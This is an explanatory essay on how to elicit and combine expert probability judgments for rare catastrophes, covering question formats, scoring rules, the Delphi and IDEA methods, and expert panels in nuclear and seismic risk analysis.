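The default is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 25% for four ranks. Changing it by 25 points moved the answers by 16 points, which implies that α, the weight on the default, was 0.64. A far smaller weight would badly distort an estimate of a rare event. If an expert believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 but puts 5% of the weight on the 50% default, she will report 2.5%, about 250 times her real belief. Zihlmann did not test beliefs that small, and the model might not hold for them.

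Analysts can try to correct the answers afterwards. A common formula multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant, γ, which turns a probability p into p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ). If γ is above 1, the answer moves away from 50%. With γ = 1.5, an answer of 1% becomes 0.1%, so even this modest correction changes the estimate tenfold.

Choosing γ is hard. Han and Budescu fitted a version of the formula to forecasts by economists in a European Central Bank survey. For two economists forecasting the same inflation figure, the best values of γ were 0.62 and 3.91. These values would change a yes-or-no probability of 1% to 5.5% and about 1 in 64 million, respectively. Estimating γ from many forecasts gives a more stable value, but forecasts with known outcomes rarely include enough events as rare as a burst dam. Baron and colleagues found that experts need less correction than other people, so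 a value fitted to the public could overcorrect the engineer's estimate.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists debated threats to humanity with superforecasters, generalists who have a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the main results in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public, who gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the specialists.

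The researchers then asked people from the same sample again, after showing them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median answer was 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, lower than the earlier answers by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

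The second set of answers isn't necessarily better. If the chance of extinction stayed at 1 in 15 million for every 78 years, the time from 2022 to 2100, humanity could expect to last more than a billion years, compared with about a million for a typical mammal species.

The second survey changed two things at once, so it can't show how much of the drop came from asking for odds and how much from the examples:

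| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | Missing |
| "1 in X" | Missing | 1 in 15 million |

A follow-up suggests that the examples had a large effect. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several respondents chose the lowest one that remained. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described this result in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He suggests that these respondents might be badly calibrated, or might just be trying to express that the risk is very low. In either case, their answers depend on where the list ends.

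Asking for odds may itself affect the answers. People generally perceive a 5% risk as smaller than a risk of 1 in 20, according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* argued that someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might therefore be content with 0.1% but feel that 1 in 1,000 is too high. Another commenter expected the examples to matter more, and proposed an experiment in which one group would see examples of rare events as percentages and the other would see only fairly common events as odds, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). If the group shown rare events still gave much lower answers, the examples would be the main cause.

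The commenters also disagreed about whether the effect extends to experts. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought it probably affected tournament participants less than the public, because most specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. A critic agreed but replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If a change of wording lowered experts' estimates by a factor of only 1,000, a 3% chance of extinction from AI would become 0.003%.

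The AI specialists had also seen earlier estimates of the risk that could have influenced them. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven, four of which were 5%, and the specialists' median for extinction was 3%. But the superforecasters had access to the same list and gave a median of 0.38%, so the list alone can't explain the specialists' answer.

Karger gives an example of a knowledgeable person choosing a surprising number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told interviewers she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, then put that risk at about 15%.

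At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the new wording on specialists or superforecasters. It was running a larger experiment, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, on how to ask for low probabilities. Results from the first few hundred people suggested that some formats give more accurate answers than others, though Karger cautioned that this might not hold up. Such an experiment can measure accuracy on rare events with known rates, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Extinction has no base rate, so the experiment can't directly test whether the same formats give accurate answers about it.

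### Other ways to ask

An interviewer has several alternatives to asking for a percentage:

| Format | Question for the dam engineer |
|---|---|
| Odds on a logarithmic scale | Where does this dam belong on a line marked 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on? |
| Comparison with known events | Is this dam more or less likely to burst this year than a given house is to burn down? |
| Ratio to a base case | How many times as likely is it to burst as the average dam of its type? |
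| Frequency | Out of 100,000 dams like this one, how many would burst within a year? |

A logarithmic scale gives small probabilities enough space. On a 10-centimetre linear scale from 0 to 100%, 1 in 10,000 is a hundredth of a millimetre from the zero end. But a logarithmic scale must also end somewhere, and people may treat its last mark as they treated the last example in the extinction survey. Verbal labels can help at the extremes. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a scale for medical experts that combines numbers with words, and the labels at both ends include "(almost)" to make room for very small and very large probabilities. Some people misread odds, taking 1 in 700 for a larger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number.

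Karger demonstrated comparison with known events during the interview. He asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. He then told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning does and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This was one person answering one question, and Karger said that nobody yet knew whether the method helps on average. It worked here because she had some idea of how stings compare with lightning, but few people have any idea of how lightning compares with human extinction.

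An expert can estimate a very small probability as a ratio to a base case, which relies on a comparison the expert understands. If records show that 1 in 10,000 dams of a certain type bursts each year, and an engineer thinks a particular dam of that type is three times as likely to burst as the average, the estimate is 3 in 10,000 per year. Nuclear engineers have used this approach to estimate the probability of pipe breaks. Any error in the base case carries over in full to the final estimate.

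Frequencies avoid decimals, and *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* suggests that they may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%. Fixing the denominator at 100,000 also prevents experts from mistaking 1 in 700 for a higher probability than 1 in 500. The format suits dam failures because many similar dams exist. For a unique event, an expert has to imagine 100,000 versions of the world, and a frequency may be no easier to judge than a percentage.

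An interviewer can also ask for a quantile, such as the number of deaths that a pandemic has only a 1% chance of exceeding, instead of the probability that it kills more than ten million people. Forecasting tournaments have usually divided the possible values into bins and asked for the probability of each, according to *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024). In the German inflation survey, the choice of bins affected the answers. A quantile question avoids this problem because it needs no bins.

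For the dam, it is probably best to ask the engineer for a frequency with a fixed denominator, and then for a ratio to the average dam. If the two answers differ by a factor of ten, the interviewer can show her both and ask which she believes.

### Scoring an answer when nothing happens

None of these formats can show which of two experts is right about a single rare event, and waiting to see what happens is little help. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The highest possible score is zero. Suppose one engineer gives a dam a 0.1% chance of bursting this year and another gives it 0.01%:

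| | Engineer who said 0.1% | Engineer who said 0.01% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam holds | ln 0.999 = −0.0010 | ln 0.9999 = −0.0001 | 0.0009 |
| Dam bursts | ln 0.001 = −6.91 | ln 0.0001 = −9.21 | 2.30 |

Suppose one engineer puts the chance that a dam will fail at 0.1% and another puts it at 0.01%. If the dam holds, as it almost certainly will, their scores will be nearly the same, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Asking about more dams helps, but slowly. If both engineers give the same estimates for 1,000 independent dams, and the true chance is 0.1% for each, there is still a 37% chance that all the dams hold, and then the engineer who said 0.01% gets the better total score.

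The older Brier score is even less useful here. In the version Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give, it is twice the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the actual outcome, and lower is better. If the dam bursts, the two engineers score 1.996 and 1.9996, so the one who gave the burst ten times the probability gains almost nothing. Karger and his co-authors prefer the logarithmic score for this reason. If an event happens, the logarithmic score also gives minus infinity to anyone who called it impossible.

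Some scholars want to penalise underestimates of catastrophic risk more heavily than overestimates, because underestimates have worse consequences. Karger and his co-authors object that this would encourage people to exaggerate. They would collect honest probabilities first, then let policymakers decide how cautious to be.

Reciprocal scoring, a form of peer prediction, has been proposed for forecasts of the distant future. It rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Organisers randomly divide accurate forecasters into two teams that cannot see each other's work. Each team predicts the other's median answer, and the organisers can score the predictions within days, even if the question is about 2100. If a forecaster expects the other team to study the evidence carefully and report its best guess, her own best guess about the truth is also a good prediction of that team's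 answer.

This reasoning depends on what the forecaster expects of the other team. If she expects its members to save effort by writing 1% for everything, she should write 1% too. Collusion would also make the method unreliable. The organisers have to choose the teams carefully and write rules that make guessing and collusion unattractive. In the short run, skill at reciprocal scoring correlates strongly with ordinary forecasting accuracy, but nobody can yet check whether this holds for forecasts that run to 2100.

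The tournament did not reward participants for the accuracy of their own estimates of long-run risks, but they could earn money by predicting the answers of superforecasters and other experts. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that those who predicted others best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. They may have had better judgment in general, or they may only have been better at guessing other people's answers.

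Reciprocal scoring also can't correct an error that both teams share. Suppose asking for a percentage leads most people to answer 2% when the true chance is 1 in 10,000. A forecaster who knows the true chance and knows how the others will answer will earn the most by answering 2%.

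## Exchanging reasons in rounds: the Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

One dam engineer may know that the drains are blocked, while another knows how often similar dams have burst abroad. If an analyst only averages their answers, neither engineer learns what the other knows. They could meet and talk, but rank and confidence may then sway the group more than knowledge does. In *Delphi*, Dalkey (1967) cites psychological research in which the person who talked most, competent or not, had a strong influence on the group's opinion. Committees also spend time on irrelevant matters and press members to compromise. A group has at least as much information, and at least as much misinformation, as any one of its members.

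The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at RAND, is meant to let panellists share information without social pressure. They see one another's answers only in anonymous summaries between rounds, so nobody can defer to the most senior person. After the last round, the organiser reports a statistic, usually the median, as the group's answer.

### A Delphi study, round by round

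In 1967 Helmer demonstrated the Delphi method at a management conference. Eisbernd's *The Use of the Delphi Method Within the Defense Department* follows one question from the demonstration through all four rounds. The question was in what year nuclear fusion power would become commercially competitive with hydroelectric power. A hundred people volunteered, and Helmer kept the 23 who rated themselves most expert.

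| Round | What panellists saw beforehand | Median answer | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question only | 1990 | 1979 to 2005 |
| 2 | Median and middle half from round 1 | 1985 | 1977 to 2025 |
| 3 | The same figures from round 2, with reasons | 1985 | 1980 to 2030 |
| 4 | The same figures from round 3, with counterarguments | 1990 | 1985 to 2030 |

In the second round, anyone whose new answer fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers had to give a brief reason. Some expected fusion early because water shortages would force its development within ten years. Others expected it late because electricity was already cheap, or because containing the hot fuel seemed impossible. In the third round, one panellist compared that last objection to saying that airplanes will never fly. Another replied that nobody had demonstrated containment or was close to doing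 so. In the fourth round, panellists gave their final answers without further argument.

Answers usually move closer together over the rounds, but here the range covering the middle half of them widened from 26 years to 45, and the median ended where it started. Fusion power still does not compete with hydroelectric power in 2026, so at least half of the panel gave dates that were 36 years or more too early, and the objection about containment was a better guide than the median.

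The arguments also revealed problems that the median alone would not have shown. Eisbernd points out that the question combined two dates, when fusion would become possible and when it would become cheap, and that some panellists seem to have confused fusion with fission.

Most Delphi studies ask many questions at once and send them by post or online, which gives panellists time to look things up between rounds. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend 5 to 20 experts from different specialities, though some panels are far larger, including one of 272 experts on the risks of AI. They suggest about three rounds. In one experiment, the quality of answers rose until the fourth round, and in another, accuracy peaked at the third and then fell. Some panellists drop out after each round, and they may be the busiest rather than the least able.

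### An IDEA study

The IDEA protocol also collects private answers, but panellists exchange their reasons in conversation. In an invented example, five engineers have to estimate how many of 100,000 dams like the one they are assessing would burst within a year.

1. **Investigate.** Each engineer reads the evidence and privately gives the facilitator a range and a best guess, with reasons. The best guesses are 2, 5, 10, 60 and 400. The facilitator shows everyone all the answers under code names.
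2. **Discuss.** The facilitator asks why the number might be as low as 2 or as high as 400, without asking who gave those answers. It turns out that the engineer who said 400 was counting dams that overflow without bursting. The engineer who said 60 has read an inspection report that describes blocked drains, which the others had not seen.
3. **Estimate.** Each engineer privately answers again. The one who said 400 now says 50, and the one who said 60 stays there. The other three move up to 5, 20 and 30.
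4. **Aggregate.** The analyst averages the second set of answers, which gives 33.

The highest answer is still twelve times the lowest. The facilitator doesn't try to narrow the gap, because the discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence.

A Delphi study could have brought out the same two facts, but only if the engineers had written them down and the organiser had passed them on. Nobody could have asked a follow-up question until the next round. A short conversation might also have cleared up the confusion between fusion and fission. But when people talk, their arguments often reveal their views, so a respected engineer can still sway the others.

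| | Committee | Delphi | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do members know who gave which answer? | Yes | No | Not officially, but they may guess from the discussion |
| How do they exchange reasons? | In conversation | In writing, through the organiser | In conversation, with a facilitator |
| What is the group's answer? | Whatever the members agree on | Median or mean of the last private answers | Average of the second private answers |
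| Is agreement a goal? | Usually | Not required, but organisers often seek it | No |

Delphi's inventors were inconsistent about whether the method aimed for agreement. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. Four years later, Dalkey wrote that the procedure did not particularly aim for unanimity and that opinions normally still differed in the last round.

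### Does a narrower spread mean a more accurate answer?

The experiment that Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963 dated from the early 1950s, and RAND had kept it secret for about a decade. Four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer estimated how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. After a series of questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and 360.

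The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2. Nobody learned the right number, so the experiment cannot show whether the panel became more accurate.

Imitation alone could have narrowed the range this much. Suppose that in each round every expert moves halfway towards the group's median on a logarithmic scale, without learning anything. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest then shrinks to its square root each round, from 100 to 10, then 3.2, then 1.8. After three rounds the experts nearly agree, but their median is no more accurate than at the start, because nobody has crossed it and so it hasn't moved.

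The median improves only if some people move past it toward the truth. This can happen if those who know least are the most willing to change their answers. Eisbernd describes such a pattern in RAND's later experiments. In the first round, the people who would stick to their answers were more accurate than the rest. By the second, the others had changed their answers enough that the group as a whole was more accurate than those who had kept theirs.

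Those experiments used questions with answers that the organisers could look up. In 1968 Dalkey's team asked students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Dalkey (1969) reports in *The Delphi Method* that answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. The correlation between the spread of a group's first answers and the error of its median was 0.26, so the spread accounted for only about 7% of the variation in error. The relationship was much clearer when results were averaged over many questions, with error rising in proportion to spread. Close agreement in the first round therefore suggests a smaller error on average, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on any single question.

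After feedback, agreement is an even weaker sign of accuracy. Eisbernd writes that the spread of estimates was related to their error in the first round but not in later ones, because people moved more toward the previous median than toward the true answer. He concludes that the narrower range in later rounds implies unwarranted accuracy. Analysts who use disagreement to measure uncertainty should therefore take it from the first round.

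People's answers can also converge without feedback. In an experiment that Dalkey described in 1967, 23 people answered 20 factual questions, received feedback and answered again. A control group of 11 answered the same questions twice, without feedback or a reminder of their first answers. On all but two questions, the answers converged about as much in the control group, which was also just as accurate. Much of the effect seems to have come from thinking about the question a second time. Feedback did make some difference. In the group that received it, the middle half of the second answers lay inside the middle half of the first ones on every question, but in the control group this happened on only 13 of the 20.

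### Comparisons with averages and meetings

To justify the extra effort, Delphi's final answers should be more accurate than a simple average of answers from people who never interact. Rowe and Wright count twelve studies in which they were more accurate, two in which they were less accurate and two with no substantial difference. This evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because only five of the twelve reported significant gains, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. The other seven found gains that were not significant, that appeared in most cases but not all, or that appeared only under certain conditions.

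The gains can also be small. In RAND's main set of experiments, another round made the group's answer more accurate in 64% of cases and less accurate in 36%, according to Eisbernd.

Rowe and Wright count five studies that favour Delphi over ordinary meetings, one that favours meetings and two ties. An early RAND comparison shows how weak such evidence can be. Ten graduate students formed two groups of five, and each group answered ten questions by questionnaire and ten by discussion. In the discussions, each group had to pick a leader at random, list everything its members knew, work out the answer in several ways and then try to agree. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 of the 20 questions. A fair coin would come up heads at least 13 times in 20 tosses about 13% of the time, so this could easily be chance. The questionnaire groups were also more accurate in their second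 round than in their fourth, perhaps because they were tired.

RAND tested something close to the IDEA sequence decades before the protocol existed. Twenty-three people privately answered 20 questions, saw the group's median and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and gave a third private answer. Dalkey counted how often the median of the whole group became more or less accurate:

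| Step | More accurate | No change | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seeing the median and quartiles | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After the discussion | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| From first answer to last | 11 | 0 | 9 |

The discussion helped about as often as it hurt. But the participants were students guessing at almanac facts, who may have had little evidence to share. In the dam example, discussion helped because one engineer had read a report that the others had not.

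Other researchers have tested the nominal group technique, in which experts also give private estimates before and after a conversation. Rowe and Wright cite two studies in which it produced more accurate judgments than Delphi, three that found no notable difference and one in which Delphi did better. This evidence doesn't favour either design. Delphi is cheaper because nobody has to meet, but conversation is probably better when the experts may be interpreting the question differently.

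Requiring a group to agree may do more harm than letting it talk. In a study by Robert Campbell that Dalkey summarises, graduate students made short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups that could use any method were more accurate on two. Campbell then had each group meet and reach a consensus on four or five of the indices. One Delphi group made its answers worse on three of four indices, and the other on four of five. Of the other two groups, one improved its answers on three of four and the other on three of five, perhaps because their members had more left to learn from one another. Both Delphi and IDEA avoid a forced consensus by taking the final answers in private.

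Two of the studies in Rowe and Wright's review are especially relevant to rare catastrophes. Parenté and colleagues found in 1984 that repeated rounds improved predictions of when an event would happen, but not of whether it would happen. Most questions about catastrophes are about whether they will happen. Jolson and Rossow found in 1971 that panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own fields and less accurate on other questions. It may be hard to tell which experts' field an unprecedented event belongs to.

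### The charge of manufactured agreement

By 1974 researchers had published hundreds of Delphi studies, and RAND, which had invented the method, commissioned a critique of it. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that the method produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus" and that governments and companies should stop using it until experiments had shown it to be sound. He also asked whether organisers should report only the middle half of the answers or also the full range, including the range in the first round.

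The standard Delphi procedure gives some grounds for the criticism that it encourages conformity. Only panellists whose answers lie far from the median have to justify them in writing, so the easiest way to avoid the extra work is to move towards the median. A panellist may also assume that the majority knows something she doesn't, even though the others may be assuming the same about her.

Rowe and Wright propose showing participants each other's reasons. In an experiment they published in 1996, some people made their forecasts again without feedback, some first saw the group's means and medians, and some first saw other people's reasons but no averages. Those who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. The other two groups made larger changes, but these did not tend to make their forecasts more accurate. Accuracy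 improved most in the group that saw reasons.

Rowe and Wright therefore recommend showing panellists the average together with anonymous reasons from everyone, including people near the middle. Two experts who both say 1% may have different reasons, and one may be relying on a mistake that the other could correct. Asking everyone for reasons also removes the incentive to move towards the median to avoid writing them. Rowe and Wright call this advice tentative. Their experiment did not test reasons and averages together. An earlier experiment by Best found that the combination can work better than averages alone, but neither study compared the combination with reasons alone.

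An organiser who feeds back reasons can still influence the result by choosing which ones to pass on. Eisbernd thought a skilled organiser should filter out speculation and emotion, and that Helmer should have removed the claim that containing fusion fuel was impossible. That claim was too strong, but the side that made it proved right about the date. To avoid wrongly removing arguments, an organiser can pass on all of them, only correcting spelling and removing names, and publish the originals afterwards.

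### When experts still disagree

If panellists have exchanged reasons and still disagree, more rounds may only wear down the minority. Rowe and Wright say that an organiser should stop when the answers are stable, even if they are far apart, and should not add rounds in the hope of forcing agreement between people with fundamental grounds for their views.

*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) reports a Delphi study of biological weapons in which the experts' disagreement was an important result. The study aimed to inform decisions about dual-use research, meaning legitimate research that someone could misuse to cause harm. The paper argues that judging the security risks of such research requires knowing how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security and how great the risk is that legitimate research will be misused. The study put these questions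 to 59 experts with varied experience. It also asked them who was most likely to carry out a biological attack and with what agent, whether intelligence agencies could anticipate it, and which biodefence experiments were appropriate.

The experts' opinions remained diverse. Eurasia Review's *Experts Disagree Over Bioweapons Threat* reports that, in many cases, those trained as biological scientists thought the use of bioweapons less likely than the other participants did. It concludes that this diversity made it harder to develop a system for regulating dual-use research.

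A split by profession could have several causes. Biologists may know more about how hard it is to grow and spread a pathogen, while security specialists may know more about who would want to. Biologists might also be reluctant to see their own field as dangerous, and people who work on threats for a living might be too quick to see them. Exchanging evidence should bring the two groups' answers closer if they disagree because they have different evidence, but it may not if they have different interests or habits of mind.

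When professions disagree, the choice of panel can determine the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel has 30 biologists, who all put the chance of an attack at 5%, and 29 other experts, who all put it at 40%. The median is 5%. If a security specialist replaces one of the biologists, the median becomes 40%. The mean barely changes, from 22.2% to 22.8%, but nobody on the panel believes either figure. When a panel splits like this, the organiser should report the 5% and the 40% separately, with the reasons for each and the number of people who gave it.

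## How nuclear panels represent the range of informed opinion

When a panel splits, an organiser can report both answers, but engineers designing a reactor need to know how strong an earthquake it must withstand. In the 1980s, two American research groups tried to work this out for nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied 69 sites for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), funded by the utilities, studied 56 of them. Many of their results differed widely, although the two groups consulted some of the same experts.

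Both used probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, which estimates the annual probability that the ground at a site will shake harder than a given amount. The analyst needs a map of where earthquakes start, an estimate of how often each area produces earthquakes of each size, and a ground-motion model, which predicts the shaking at a given distance from an earthquake of a given magnitude. Large earthquakes are so uncommon in the eastern United States that experts can reasonably disagree about all three.

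Analysts often organise such disagreements in a logic tree. It looks like an event tree, but its branches are rival scientific models instead of things that might happen, and the weight on each branch expresses how credible the model is. Here is an invented tree with two source maps, weighted 60% and 40%, and two ground-motion models, weighted 70% and 30%:

| Path | Weight | Annual chance of strong shaking |
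|---|---|---|
| Map 1, model A | 42% | 2 in 100,000 |
| Map 2, model A | 28% | 4 in 100,000 |
| Map 1, model B | 18% | 10 in 100,000 |
| Map 2, model B | 12% | 20 in 100,000 |

Each number in the last column is a measure of chance, and the differences between rows reflect lack of knowledge. The weighted mean is about 6 in 100,000, and the median is 4 in 100,000.

Livermore questioned 11 experts on earthquake sources and five on ground motion, and ran the calculation for all 55 pairs of a source expert and a ground-motion expert. EPRI put its earthquake specialists into six teams, while a small group of analysts chose and weighted three ground-motion models.

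### How one expert could dominate the mean

The two groups' medians differed much less than their means. For the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, the US Department of Energy's *Current Department of Energy Orders and Requirements* (1992) describes the medians as generally consistent and the difference in means as extreme. This was awkward for the department because its safety goals used means.

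The gap carried over into estimates of reactor accidents. The NRC calculated the annual chance of earthquake damage to the core at two plants, once with Livermore's results and once with EPRI's. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, Livermore's results gave a mean roughly 25 times as high as EPRI's and a median roughly six times as high. At Surry in Virginia, the mean was about 5 times as high and the median about 2.5 times.

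A mean is sensitive to a single high answer. Suppose five experts use their ground-motion models to estimate the annual chance of strong shaking, and their answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 in 100,000. The median is 3 and the mean is 22, which is higher than four of the five answers. Without the fifth expert, the median and the mean are both 2.5.

Something similar happened at Livermore, where the mean generally lay above the 85th percentile, according to DOE's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* (1992). Ground-motion expert 5's model could dominate the highest results, especially for plants on rock. Critics questioned how the expert had adapted western US ground-motion data to the east, and whether the model fitted eastern recordings as well as rival models did. In its *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992), DOE told sites that wanted to use the two studies to take the medians and leave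 out expert 5's model.

The critics may have been right about the model, but they raised their doubts after seeing its effect on the answer. EPRI's lower estimates had problems too. Comparisons with past earthquakes suggested that some of its teams had underestimated how often earthquakes occur, and DOE thought EPRI's choice of three ground-motion models might understate the uncertainty.

### A badly chosen question

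Expert 5 was only part of the explanation. Livermore had also asked its earthquake specialists a question that they could not answer well. Seismologists describe how often earthquakes of different sizes occur with the Gutenberg–Richter relationship:

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

Here N is the number of earthquakes a year of at least magnitude m, a sets the overall rate, and b sets how quickly the number falls as magnitude rises. Livermore asked experts for a and b, and then for the uncertainty in each. But the two depend on each other. Small earthquakes are common enough to count, so an expert who raises a must also raise b to stay consistent with the record.

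Suppose an expert gives 3 ± 0.8 for a and 1 ± 0.2 for b:

| a | b | Magnitude 4 and above | Magnitude 7 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 3.8 | 1.2 | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 40,000 years |
| 2.2 | 0.8 | 1 in 10 years | 1 in 2,500 years |
| 3.8 | 0.8 | 4 a year | 1 in 63 years |

The first three rows fit a record of one moderate earthquake every ten years. The last row is off by a factor of 40 and implies a devastating earthquake about once in a lifetime. Even if no expert believes this combination, a computer that draws a and b independently will include it, which will raise the mean.

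Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* describes how Livermore questioned its experts again in 1992. Livermore used interviews instead of questionnaires, and the interviewers showed each expert the earthquake rates that the earlier answers implied, next to the historical record. They then asked directly for the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes, with bounds. The experts' preferred values changed little, but their uncertainty shrank at every magnitude. Livermore also held a workshop on ground motion and questioned its ground-motion experts again.

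For a peak acceleration of 0.2g (a fifth of gravitational acceleration), the revision cut Livermore's mean hazard by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site. The new earthquake rates alone accounted for a factor of 5. The new results were closer to EPRI's, though this does not prove either group right.

### The reactor panels of NUREG-1150

During the same years, the NRC was using expert panels to study what happens inside a reactor during an accident. NUREG-1150, the successor to WASH-1400, came out in 1990 and covered five plants. Its analysts gave the panels important physical questions that experiments and computer models could not settle. One panel considered eight questions about structures, all listed in NRC records, including the pressure at which the containment buildings at Zion, Surry and Peach Bottom would fail. Experts also judged how much the containment pressure would jump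 if molten fuel broke through the reactor vessel.

Each expert gave a probability distribution, and the analysts averaged the distributions with equal weights. Suppose, for simplicity, that the pressure in a building reaches 7 atmospheres, and that one expert is certain the building would fail at 6 atmospheres, another at 8 and a third at 10. Averaging their distributions gives a one in three probability of failure. The building has only one failure pressure, so this probability reflects uncertainty about what that pressure is, not randomness. To carry this uncertainty through to the final result, the analysts ran the whole risk model many times, each time drawing a value from each panel's distribution.

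Reviewers of the 1987 first draft of NUREG-1150 objected that it relied on informal judgments from too narrow a group of experts and documented them poorly. The NRC then recruited more widely, trained the experts in giving probabilities and recorded their reasons. But averaging experts' estimates cannot correct for an accident that none of them considered. NRC staff advised caution about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because the analysis might have left out some kinds of accident.

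### The SSHAC process

In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, who had helped review WASH-1400. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded that seismic hazard studies differed mainly because of their procedures, not the earth science. The committee did not try to decide which of the two earthquake studies was correct.

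The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) blamed part of the trouble with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's seismic hazard study on how the laboratory combined its experts' answers. To avoid influencing the experts, Livermore's staff kept discussion to a minimum and combined the answers mechanically. Nobody was responsible for asking whether the combined result made sense. Under the SSHAC process, a person or small team called the integrator must take intellectual responsibility for the result and defend it.

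The process has four levels, and a project can use different levels for different questions:

| Level | What the integrator does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the literature and weights the models |
| 2 | Also contacts the people who developed the models and data |
| 3 | Also brings them together to debate in workshops |
| 4 | Leads a panel of experts who each weigh the models themselves |

Budnitz and his co-authors give the example of a bridge in southern Illinois. For an ordinary bridge, an engineer could work at Level 1 and read earlier hazard studies of the area. At Level 2, the engineer would also call the geologist who thinks large earthquakes strike the nearby Wabash Valley every 250 to 500 years and ask how well the evidence dates those earthquakes. If the bridge were very important and its funding depended on this one question, the project could study that question in a Level 3 workshop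 and leave everything else at Level 1.

Each expert has a defined role. A proponent argues for a particular model, and a resource expert explains a particular dataset. An evaluator weighs all the models, including any they developed. One person can play several roles, but not at the same time. For example, someone who developed a model may first defend it as a proponent, but then has to judge, as an evaluator, how much weight it deserves relative to the other models.

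At Level 4, evaluators first give their own distribution for the uncertain quantity. Then they act as integrators and estimate the distribution that the whole informed technical community would give. The committee described its aim as representing "the center, the body, and the range" of that community's interpretations. The centre is where the most credible values lie, the body is how the weight spreads around them, and the range is how far the defensible values extend.

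This distribution describes what the expert community would think if all its members had studied the same data and taken part in the same discussions as the panel, so a poll could not measure it. If 90 seismologists out of 100 favour an old model because they haven't seen a new set of recordings, a poll would give it 90%, but an evaluator who has seen the recordings might give it 20%. The evaluator also weighs the arguments for each model instead of counting its supporters. The drawback is that nobody can check the evaluator's estimate, because the community it describes is partly imaginary.

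### Agreeing on how much to disagree

The committee expected experts to disagree about the best model but hoped they could agree on how to represent their disagreement, and it tested this in two workshops on ground motion. After long discussion, the experts still differed over which single model they would use. But when they spread weights over all the models, their weights were very similar. One participant said it was "astonishing how much everyone now agrees." The agreement may partly reflect the two days they spent in the same room, since answers can also converge in a Delphi study without becoming more accurate.

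A Level 4 ground-motion study repeats this sequence on a larger scale. After several months of preparation, a large group meets for two or three days to examine the data and the strengths and weaknesses of each type of model. Proponents then run their models for chosen cases, such as a magnitude 5 earthquake 10 kilometres away. Evaluators see the results and send in their own estimates, using any combination of models. A smaller group then meets to discuss the differences, and the integrator asks people to restate one another's arguments. The evaluators revise their estimates over the following month or so. The committee imagined that a region would need such an exercise every five to ten years.

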